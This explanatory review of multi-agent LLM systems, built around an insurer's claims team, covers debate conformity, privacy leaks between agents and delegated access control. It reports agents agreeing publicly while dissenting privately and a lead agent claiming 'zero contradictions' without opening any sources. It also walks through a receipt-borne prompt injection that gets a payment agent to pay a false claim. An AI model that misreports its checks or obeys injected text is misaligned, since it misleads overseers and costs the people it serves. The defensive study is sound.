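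VentureBeat's sponsored article *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports a much higher failure rate. It says that Outshift, a division of Cisco, staged debates among teams of five agents, and that 75% ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. The article doesn't name the tasks or models or give the number of debates, and Outshift doesn't appear to have published the study. The article links to the failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, but for a different figure. It also promotes Outshift's products for coordinating agents. Even if the 75% is accurate, it could reflect unusually hard questions, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a team will fail.

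### How often agents abandon correct answers

Researchers have used a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch to measure the pressure to agree. In his experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they often repeated it.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. Each model answered alone, then in a group after six scripted peers had answered. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model got right alone but wrong in the group. In the simplest test, the peers all gave a wrong answer. In two others, the peers first answered several earlier questions, either correctly before giving a wrong answer or wrongly before giving the correct one.

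| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right, then wrong | Peers wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In the last column, the peers gave the correct answer and the model moved away from it, which looks more like distrust of a group with a bad record than conformity. Still, both kinds of history can make an agent abandon a correct answer that it would have given alone.

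Larger models were generally more independent. When the peers were wrong, Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B. Following the group also helped when the peers were right, with Qwen2-72B correcting 56.1% of the answers it had got wrong alone. An agent that never changed its answers would keep the correct ones but lose these corrections.

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the switching might have happened without any peers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, accounted for this by asking a single question many times and comparing the distribution of answers before and after the model saw a made-up consensus. They found that current frontier models still conform.

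A model's initial confidence may be the best predictor of whether it conforms. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly alone, then showed it up to nine participants who had all chosen the same wrong answer. On a broad exam-style test, they measured confidence as the probability the model had originally assigned to its answer. Initial confidence was clearly higher on questions where a model never conformed than on those where it conformed at least once.

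Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Agents in a debate are therefore most likely to abandon correct answers on hard questions.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that agreement among the peers matters more than their presence. Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly fell when the peers gave a random mixture of wrong answers. Confident phrasing, such as "I am sure it is Kings", made models conform more than neutral phrasing. An agent's tone can therefore give its answer extra weight whether or not the answer is right, whereas the martingale model assumes equal weights.

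Why models conform is less clear. Reid and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable to users leads them to agree with other agents as well. However, Zhu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than the same models before that training. This finding counts against a simple version of the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because such training may include more than agreeableness.

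Agents may also agree in public without changing their position in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents debated in a shared channel and also answered off the record. The two sets of answers diverged when the prompts gave an agent a relationship that favoured agreement, but not after several rounds of discussion alone. The agent's off-the-record answers then became more sceptical. A unanimous transcript can therefore omit an objection that an agent would have raised in private.

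### Teams with a leader produce fewer ideas

When agents look for ideas, discussion can narrow the options even if no answer is wrong. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams write over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains, so ten near-copies score close to 1 and ten unrelated proposals close to 10. Five experts compared pairs of sets and agreed with the score on which was more diverse 87% of the time.

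Giving agents different specialisms didn't guarantee diverse proposals. Teams of experts from different fields had the least diverse proposals, with a score of 4.65, while teams made up only of early-career researchers had the most diverse, at 8.08. Proposals from teams led by a senior expert clustered almost as tightly as those from agents with no roles.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the combination of expertise and hierarchy narrows the range of ideas. Seniority alone doesn't explain the narrowing, because senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones when all agents could talk as equals. The interdisciplinary teams received the highest quality rating, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88 for the junior teams. They might therefore suit a user who needs one good proposal, but someone looking for several directions to explore would lose a lot of variety.

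The team structures ranked in the same order when Chen and colleagues mixed different underlying models. Mixing models therefore doesn't remove the effect of hierarchy, though it might add some diversity to every structure.

Adding agents made little difference. The score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The narrowing of ideas would also be hard to notice in a single session, because ideas spread out a little as a discussion went on, but separate sessions on the same topic ended up with similar ideas.

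### Critics and judges with the same blind spots

A critic can approve a wrong answer without group pressure. The insurer's critic shares a model with the assessor, so the assessor's explanation of a misread clause may look correct to it. A judge at the end of a debate has the same problem, and if all the debaters already agree, it has no competing argument to consider.

Suppose the assessor gets 100 claims wrong in a year. A critic that independently catches 70% of errors would miss 30. If the critic shares the assessor's misreading on 60 of the claims, it can catch errors only among the other 40. At the same 70% rate, it catches 28 errors and approves the remaining 72 wrong claims.

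*L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, describes a debate in which one agent misread an exception in a legal article, the two others said they agreed, and the misreading lasted until the end. The study concludes that extra computation is not enough and that such teams need outside sources, such as earlier court decisions. This is consistent with Pitre and colleagues' experiment, in which a retrieval tool roughly halved the failure rate on questions requiring several linked facts.

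An external check helps because its result doesn't depend on what the agents believe. A test suite runs a program and shows whether its output is right, and a network operator's records show whether the public supply failed at an address. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks a check that someone can run or measure above a conversation among models with shared assumptions. In the martingale model, the check gives the right answer more weight than a wrong one, as Choi and colleagues did with the answer key.

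The check has to cover the actual mistake, though. A test suite finds only the faults it tests for, and a source document can supply a missing fact but won't necessarily correct a misreading. All five assessors in the example had the policy in front of them. An outage record would settle their claim because it shows directly that the public supply was working.

Agents also can't be relied on to run the check. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. Agents in that study verified claims only where the procedure forced them to, for example through an automatic comparison of outputs. The insurer should therefore have ordinary software look up the outage before any agent can approve the claim.

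### Keeping the answers independent

Reid and colleagues recommend hiding other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. The vote-only results from Choi and colleagues are the best evidence for this, since the votes count answers that agents gave before seeing any others. Voting also takes less computation than debate. But agents that only vote can't share facts, which matters if each has different documents. A team that needs discussion can still save the first answers and flag any case where those answers differed, even if the agents later agree.

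Pitre and colleagues found that an early answer or a dominant agent had set the course of the discussion in 571 of the failed debates, or about 18%. If agents speak in turn, changing the order prevents the same agent from always setting the direction. This takes almost no extra work, but one agent still has to speak first, and Reid and colleagues don't report how much changing the order helps.

Shortening the history reduces conformity, but only to a limited extent. In the test where trusted peers began giving wrong answers, Llama3-70B abandoned 44.4% of its correct answers after five earlier rounds and 33.9% after one. Cutting the history can also remove evidence or a correct objection. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced the repeated answers with one sentence stating what everyone had chosen, which reduced conformity without dropping any information about the vote.

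They also added a participant who gave a different wrong answer from the majority, and even this dissenter made models more likely to keep their correct answers. The effect was largest for Gemma2 and Llama3, and smaller for Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less without a dissenter. In a live team, an assigned dissenter requires an extra set of model calls and may also persuade agents to abandon a correct majority view. The experiment couldn't show this for factual questions because the majority was always wrong.

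*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that agents in ordinary debate also often delete a disputed step without replacing it and adopt an answer without its reasoning. The paper proposes making each agent list its claims and the grounds for them, then agree or disagree with every claim the others made. In the insurance example, A would have had to respond to D's point about the public supply. This method makes it harder for an agent to drop a point without explanation, but agents that share a misreading can still agree with each other's claims one by one.

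The studies differ on when to end a debate. *L-MAD* recommends ending it as soon as all the agents agree, to keep them from drifting away from a correct answer. *From Debate to Decision* warns that this rule also makes wrong answers final when the agents agree on them. That paper uses a statistical test that lists every answer still plausible at a chosen error rate, and withholds a decision if the list has more than one answer. The two positions are compatible if agreement ends the discussion but isn't enough to authorise an action, such as a payment.

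Making agents less willing to compromise can also make a team easier to mislead. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams did up to 41.1% worse than their best member on machine-learning benchmarks, even when told who the expert was, because they averaged expert and non-expert views. But this averaging also made teams more robust against a member that was trying to mislead them. The insurer controls all its assessors, so it needs that protection less and can collect five blind answers, check the outage record and send any split vote to the claims officer.

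## How private information leaks between agents

Agents on a team have to share information, but each needs only part of it. Suppose a power cut spoils a customer's insulin, and she claims $180 for it. She attaches a doctor's note to show that she has a prescription, and the note includes her diagnosis of type 1 diabetes. The assessor needs the note to decide the claim. The payment agent needs only the amount and the approval, so the diagnosis shouldn't reach it.

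### Privacy as appropriate flow

The diagnosis is neither secret nor public, so those two categories can't determine who may see it. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it matches the norms of the setting where someone shared it. This test is based on five features of the flow.

| Feature | Intake agent to assessor | Assessor to payment agent |
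|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | Intake agent | Assessor |
| Recipient | Assessor | Payment agent |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Condition of transfer | Only for deciding this claim | Only for deciding this claim |
| Result | Appropriate | Violation, because the payment agent doesn't decide claims |

Using information for a new purpose can also be a violation, even when the recipient was allowed to have it. If the assessor used the same note to raise the price of the customer's life insurance, the insurer would have broken the condition on which she shared her diagnosis.

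Context leakage occurs when one party's information reaches another party who should not have it. It can happen without an attacker or an outsider. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes three levels of seriousness. At the first, an agent shares more than the task requires. At the second, the extra copies make a breach more likely. At the third, an unauthorised party gets the data. Even the first level may be unlawful, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to use only the personal data they need for a purpose (data minimisation).

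### Why checking the final answer is not enough

In early privacy tests such as ConfAIde (2023), a single model answered questions, so the tests couldn't detect leaks inside a team. El Yagoubi and colleagues looked for these leaks in 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task included 29 sensitive fields, but the agents needed only three. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task once as a single agent and once as a team of a coordinator and a worker. A channel counted as leaking if at least one unneeded field appeared in it.

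The table shows how the customer's diagnosis could leak through each channel and how often the teams in the study leaked there.

| Channel | How the diagnosis could leak | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The payment notice to a joint policyholder mentions her diabetes | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | The assessor forwards the whole claim file to the payment agent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | An agent saves the diagnosis in notes that all agents can read on later claims | 46.7% |
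| Tool inputs | The assessor sends the diagnosis to an outside outage service that needs only an address and a date | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Logs | Software records the assessor's reasoning about the diagnosis | Higher than for tool inputs |

The results for tool inputs and logs come from a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model.

Single agents leaked private information in 43.2% of final answers, a higher rate than the teams. But in 41.7% of all team runs, the messages or memory leaked and the final answer did not. A reviewer who read only final answers would have missed these runs, which make up about 60% of the runs with a leak in any of the first three channels. The paper's abstract describes the 41.7% as a share of violations, but it is a share of runs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then produced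 an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Half of the tasks included an attack, but messages leaked just as often without one (69.3%). In a smaller attack-free test of four agent frameworks, they leaked in only 28 to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this gap to the attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts that, so the rate probably depends on the choice of tasks. They also count sharing unneeded data as a leak, even when both agents belong to the same organisation. A company that trusts all its agents and secures its logs may consider some of these leaks acceptable.

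### Facts that identify someone only in combination

Some leaks don't appear in any single message. Suppose the insurer also runs a health scheme for a company with 10,000 employees. A manager hears that an unnamed employee is receiving treatment for depression and puts a harmless-looking question about the case to each of three agents. The first agent replies that the employee works in the Perth office, like 2% of staff. The second replies that the employee took leave in the first week of March, like 5% of staff, and the third that the employee works nights, like 10%. If the three facts are independent, the number of employees who fit all of them is, on average:

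10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1

Combining the agents' facts narrows the possible matches to 200 people after the first fact, ten after the second and about one after the third. Each fact alone fits at least 200 people, so an agent that checked only its own answer would see no problem.

The manager can't be sure they have found the right person. The patient fits all three facts, and on average about one other employee does too. The probability that nobody else fits is about 37%. A fourth independent fact that applies to 10% of staff would raise that probability to about 90%. Related facts narrow the search less than independent ones. If everyone in the Perth office works nights, the third fact adds nothing, and about ten candidates remain.

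*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, calls this outcome "composition". It distinguishes composition from inference, in which the private fact can be deduced from a single response. It concludes that controls on individual steps are least effective against composition.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested 119 scenarios of this kind. In one example, one agent held customers' names, another held their purchases and a third held their insurance claims. Together, the records showed that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests he was worried about his heart.

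An attacking agent questioned the others in each scenario. It started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are close to a worst case. The table gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, followed by the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
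| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Agents pool their query histories, and any one of them can block an answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Estimating the questioner's aims stopped most attacks but also led agents to refuse more harmless requests. Pooling the agents' histories avoided most of these extra refusals for the two weaker models. For GPT-5, a simpler defence did about as well. Each agent received a list of sensitive combinations and its own past queries, and together the agents stopped 92% of attacks, while 64% of harmless requests succeeded. Pooling also creates a risk, because the shared history gathers in one place the facts that the agents are trying to keep apart.

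### Leaks in newer models

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks in which several users share one agent system. They labelled every fact by whether the task required it and which users could see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11 but not that she has a medical appointment. The agents could complete every task without revealing anything inappropriate, and they had strong instructions to protect privacy.

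In one arrangement, a single agent had all the data. In the other two, each user had an agent that held only that user's data, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator (centralised) or directly (decentralised).

| Arrangement | Model | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong user | Required facts gathered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
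| Single | GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 100% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| Single | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Centralised | GPT-6 Astra | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
| Centralised | Claude Fable 5.1 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Decentralised | GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Decentralised | Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

The 100% violation rate for single agents is true by definition, because all users share one agent that can see everything. The other violation rates count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. Even so, for every model and arrangement, at least 79.6% of runs either leaked something or missed a required fact.

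The agents seldom leaked facts unrelated to the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed 0.2% of unrelated personal details. But it revealed 35.7% of private details attached to a required fact, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. The customer's diagnosis is an attached detail, because it arrives in the same note as the proof of her prescription.

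Privacy is harder to protect when the private facts matter to the outcome. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) staged 200 negotiations among three to seven agents on subjects such as funding and admissions. In one, an official had a hidden reason to want a quick deal on renewable energy, and his agent hinted at this reason to another party. GPT-5 agents leaked 35.1% of private facts when they had to work out what was sensitive, and 25.0% when the prompt listed what to protect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most of these leaks were hints rather than full disclosures.

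The negotiations seldom ended in agreement. GPT-5 agents without the list all accepted the same proposal in only 5.3% of cases. Juneja and colleagues report that models generally met more of a task's requirements when they leaked more, which they see as a trade-off between privacy and success. However, GPT-5 generally scored highest on the requirements and leaked least, so a better model may improve both.

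Agents can leak more private information when they work with the same user's other agents than when they work with other people's agents. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, tested personal agents that each handled one area of a user's life, such as health, money or social plans. Without privacy instructions, the eight models leaked 40 to 67% of private items, including hints, when one user's agents worked across these areas, compared with 14 to 29% when agents of different users worked together. The same weakness may exist between departments of a company, where agents have less obvious reason to withhold information than they do with a stranger.

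### Separate contexts and minimum data

Published security guidance offers limited help with these leaks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, and data leakage had the second-lowest average score of nine categories. A language model drafted the list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

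The most basic protection is to give each principal a separate context. For the insurer, this means that agents start each customer's claim with an empty history and can't open other customers' files. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, separation reduced exposure but made agents worse at collecting the information they needed. Averaged over the eight models, the share of inappropriate facts that agents used or passed on fell from 36.8% with a single agent to 26.4% in centralised teams and 19.0% in decentralised ones, partly because agents shared less information of every kind.

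Shared memory can undo the separation. Gupta and colleagues gave decentralised GPT-5.6 Sol agents private notes and a store that all of them could read. The agents gathered 14 to 25 points more of the required facts and leaked less in their messages, because they could look things up instead of asking. But exposure to the wrong user rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%, because information now leaked through the shared store.

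A second protection is to give each role the minimum data it needs. Software, rather than the assessor, should write the handoff to the payment agent and include only the claim number, the amount and the approval. The payment agent then can't reveal the diagnosis, whatever another agent persuades it to do. (Its permission to make payments is a separate matter of access control.)

It is often hard to know in advance what a task requires. When Gupta and colleagues supplied each fact in a cleaned version with a privacy label, violations fell substantially, but they describe this as an idealised condition because someone has to make those judgements first. The insurer can make them because its claims follow a fixed order, but a team doing open-ended research often can't. Limits that are too strict also prevent agents from completing some tasks. In 50 of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tasks, banning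 agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other cut the success rate to between 35 and 65%.

Instructing agents to protect private data is much less effective than withholding the data from them. In a separate test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a privacy prompt reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%.

### Placeholders and filters

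Agents often handle private values they do not need to know. Before any agent reads the claim, the insurer's software can replace the customer's name with "Customer 17" and her bank account number with "Account 17", and keep the real values in a separate store. When the payment agent asks for $180 to go to Account 17, the software looks up the account number and passes it directly to the payment system, so the number does not appear in any agent's messages, memory or reasoning.

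Placeholders work for names, account numbers and other values that agents only copy, but not for values that an agent has to reason about. For example, the assessor can't decide whether the policy covers "Medicine 4" without knowing which medicine it is. If "Customer 17" refers to the same person in every file, someone can still combine the facts attached to it. The software should therefore assign a new placeholder for each claim unless the agents need to connect the claims.

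Replacing a detail with a vaguer description is riskier. Wang and Jiang gave agents approved phrases for sensitive subjects, such as "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". Full disclosures dropped sharply, but agents began to mention subjects they would otherwise have left out. Between two parties, the overall leak rate fell only from 36% to 32%, and in groups it rose from 11% to 13%. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox. It is better for an agent to leave out a subject it has no reason to mention.

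An outbound filter checks text before it leaves an agent. Where the filter sits matters as much as how well it works. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' test, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left leaks between agents at 31%. When they tried a filter for messages and memory on 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. These results are close to a best case, because the filter had a list of the fields each channel was allowed to carry.

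A filter also has to recognise private information that has been reworded. About 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. Software that searched for known formats found only 18% of leaks in their test. Filters that use a language model can catch paraphrases, but they also remove useful facts. PrivacyChecker, the best filter that Gupta and colleagues tried on a single agent, reduced the share of inappropriate facts used from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of required facts gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

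Each agent on the claims team should therefore receive only the data it needs, with placeholders in place of private details, and filters should serve as a backup. Limiting the data comes first because an agent cannot leak a diagnosis it never received, whereas a filter has to detect the diagnosis every time it appears.

### Private data in the logs

The insurer's full log lets it explain its decisions later, but the log also collects the customer's name, her diagnosis and the assessor's reasoning about it. Keeping all of this for accountability conflicts with data minimisation, which calls for keeping as little as possible. El Yagoubi and colleagues face the same conflict, because they recommend logging every channel although logs were among the leakiest they measured.

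Removing private values from the log can destroy evidence of what caused a failure. In the refund case, the mistake began with the customer's words "cancel from 3/4". If software had replaced every date with a placeholder, an investigator would see three agents in agreement and no sign of the mistake.

The insurer can reduce the conflict by storing events and content separately. The main log would record which agent opened which document, when, and what it did next, but would refer to the doctor's note by number instead of copying it. The note would stay in the claims database under stricter access rules. The claims officer would see placeholders during routine reviews. If a claim looked wrong, the officer could request the real values, and the system would record the request and the reason.

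The insurer might also delete its copies of messages and reasoning once the period for complaints has passed, but keep the list of events for longer. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend setting retention periods for internal messages. In their study, they encrypted the traces and stored the verdicts on each leak without the sensitive values.

A hash in the event log can show later that nobody has altered the doctor's note, without revealing its contents. An ordinary hash does not protect a short value such as a diagnostic code, because anyone can hash every possible code and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

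None of the benchmarks measured how much these steps would slow an investigation. The steps also leave some risk that details will reveal private information when combined. A log entry that shows a $180 claim from a small town on the day of a power cut may identify the customer without her name, so the insurer should limit who can search the event log as well as who can open the documents.

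## Access control when agents delegate to agents

The insurer allows its payment agent to pay claims of up to $500. If this limit exists only in the agent's prompt, the model usually follows it but sometimes doesn't. If the payment system rejects larger sums, the agent can't exceed the limit, whatever its model writes. Only a limit enforced by the system is a permission, and permissions become harder to manage once agents can ask other agents to act for them.

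### Why a role in a prompt is not a permission

A language model reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence in a customer's document that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A model can also break a rule without an attacker, for example by misreading a case.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) accept that training makes models better at ignoring such text. But a trained model still follows its rules only most of the time, nobody can verify its behaviour on every possible input, and its choices leave no record of a policy decision. They therefore use the model as a first filter and have separate software make the binding decision.

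How often the first filter fails depends on the model. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 45 tasks with injected instructions. One model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 tasks, and the other in 44. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on the far stronger GPT-5.5, and none succeeded. They caution that their attacks were a fixed set, and that attackers who could adapt, in a large public competition, found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

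In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging access control by a stricter standard, namely what the agent can still do if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen fail this test by default because they leave permissions to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of protection, but they cite independent work that reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks.

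The large cloud providers do better, because their permission systems can limit which services an agent may call. However, as Surapani and colleagues point out, these systems don't record which person or task justifies a particular call, and agents that delegate to each other need that information.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request the requester had no authority to make. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, and it arises easily in teams of agents.

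Suppose the insurer drops the fixed order of its claims process and lets the four agents message each other directly. A customer claims $480 for food that never spoiled. Her receipt includes a line stating that the claim is approved and payment is overdue.

1. The intake agent reads the receipt and accepts the line as a fact about the claim. It has no payment tool.
2. It tells the payment agent that the claim is approved and asks it to pay $480.
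3. The payment agent sees a request from a colleague, confirms that $480 is under its limit and calls the payment system.
4. The payment system recognises the payment agent's credentials and sends the money.

Every agent stayed within its permissions. The intake agent only sent a message, and the payment agent paid a permitted sum to the account on file. The mistake was treating the sender's identity as proof of its authority. The payment system couldn't detect this mistake because it received only a valid request from an agent allowed to make payments.

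To fix this, the insurer changes the payment system to accept only single-use permissions. When the critic approves a claim, ordinary software records the approval in the claims database and creates a permission to pay that claim, for that amount, to the account on file.

The customer tries again. The intake agent accepts the receipt, and the payment agent relies on the intake agent's conclusion. Both repeat their earlier mistakes, but the payment system finds no permission for this claim because the critic never approved it. The system rejects the payment and logs which agent requested it.

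This control does not stop the payment if the receipt also fools the assessor and the critic, because their approval is then genuine. Access control determines who may do what, so the insurer still needs other checks to find out whether the food spoiled.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the check. A check close to the model has a lot of information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is hard to bypass but often has only a credential. The insurer's single-use permission avoids this trade-off by giving the payment system the claim number and the amount.

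### A rule for delegated authority

When one agent delegates to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first has, and usually less. Suppose a storm leads to ten claims of $300 each. A claims officer asks a coordinator agent to settle them. The coordinator passes them to a case agent, which asks the payment agent to pay. The software should allow an action a only if:

a ∈ P ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ A ∩ T

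Each letter stands for a set of actions, and the action has to belong to all of them. For the fifth claim, the sets are:

| Set | Meaning | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| P | What the principal may do now | The officer may pay any claim up to $5,000 |
| S₁ | What the officer granted the coordinator | Pay the ten storm claims, up to $1,000 each |
| S₂ | What the coordinator granted the case agent | Pay the ten storm claims, up to $400 each |
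| S₃ | What the case agent granted the payment agent | Pay the ten storm claims, $300 each |
| A | What the payment agent may ever do | Pay up to $500 to the account on file |
| T | What the present task requires | Pay $300 for claim 5 |

The only action in all six sets is a payment of $300 for claim 5 to the account on file. If the case agent asked for $450, the payment agent's limit would allow it, but the case agent's limit of $400 would not. The rule prevents a confused deputy because the payment agent's permissions can't make up for authority the requester lacks.

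Tran-Truong and colleagues built a version of this rule into a program that sits between the agents and their tools. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and the number of further handoffs it allows. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one. The program checks every action against the grant and all the grants above it.

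If every handoff only narrows authority, S₃ lies inside S₂, and S₂ inside S₁. Checking all three would be redundant only if permissions never changed.

### Why a check at the start is not enough

The officer starts the task at 9:00. The software checks all ten payments against the rule, and they all pass. By 9:10 the payment agent has paid four claims. The network operator then corrects its records to show that the power never failed in that suburb. The officer cancels the task at 9:12, which empties S₁.

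If the software checked permissions only at 9:00, the payment agent still pays the other six claims, which total $1,800. Its own credentials haven't expired, and S₂ and S₃ haven't changed. If the software checks again before each payment, it finds at claim 5 that S₁ is empty. The intersection is then empty too, so the software refuses the payment.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this situation in five workflows. In each, a worker agent tried to finish its part after someone had cancelled the main task. A fixed list of permitted destinations let all five actions through because their destinations were still on it. DelegateGuard stopped all five, as it is designed to do, so the test confirms that the program works as specified but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

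An agent's authority can also become outdated even if no one cancels it. Its token, the digital pass that lets it act, may remain valid for an hour after the task is complete. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth.

Even a fresh check on every action misses harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this by comparing each request with everything the agents have already done in the session and blocking requests that would complete a prohibited combination.

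### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Organisations have three main ways to express permissions, and each handles the false $480 claim differently.

| Model | How it decides | Rule for the payment agent | Response to the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | By the role of the agent | "Payment" may pay up to $500 | Pays, because the agent has the role |
| Attribute-based | By facts about the agent, the action and the situation | May pay if the claim's status is "approved" | Refuses, if the status comes from the claims database |
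| Capability-based | By a token that permits a specific action | May pay only with a token for that claim | Refuses, because no token exists |

Role-based access control is the simplest to run, and most companies already use it for their employees. But it is too coarse for agents, because a role gives an agent the same access to every claim, whether or not anyone has approved that claim.

Attribute-based control is more precise but depends on trustworthy facts. If the payment agent reports that a claim is approved and the software doesn't check this, the decision is based on the output of the model that the rule should restrain.

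A capability combines the name of a thing with the right to use it, like a ticket for a numbered seat. Capabilities suit delegation because an agent can give another agent a narrower capability than its own. But a broad capability, such as a token that permits "use of the payment system", protects the insurer no better than a role does.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that agents need a mixture of roles, attributes and capabilities. The insurer might use roles to decide which tools an agent can call, attributes to check the state of the claim, and a capability for each payment. If agents could act only through capabilities, a confused deputy could not arise, because no agent would have general powers that another could use. None of the frameworks in their review enforces this from the user to the tool.

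### Credentials and delegated tokens

Software must identify an agent before it can check the agent's permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. An agent with a valid credential may therefore still lack permission for the action it requests.

Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a long password that works until someone replaces it. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the service can't tell the thief from the agent. Credentials that expire within minutes or hours reduce this risk. A credential can also be tied to a secret that only the original agent holds, so a copy doesn't work without that secret.

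*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. It argues that agents should stop impersonating their users. An agent that logs in with the officer's password looks exactly like the officer. A delegated token instead names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, which also helps the insurer work out later who is responsible.

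South compares two ways to narrow a token as it moves down a chain. In token exchange, each agent requests a narrower token from a central server to give to the next agent. The server can apply current rules and cancel a token easily, but every handoff has to wait for it. In the second method, the agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting anyone. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that work this way, and recipients cannot remove the restrictions. This method is faster and suits agents from different organisations, but a cancellation may not reach tokens that agents have already passed on. Token exchange is the better fit for a team inside one company, such as the insurer's.

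Expiry times give less protection against agents than against people because agents act faster. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one request into hundreds of budget changes within seconds. A five-minute expiry would do little to limit that agent, so a cap on the number of actions the token permits would work better. The insurer's single-use permission is the strictest such cap.

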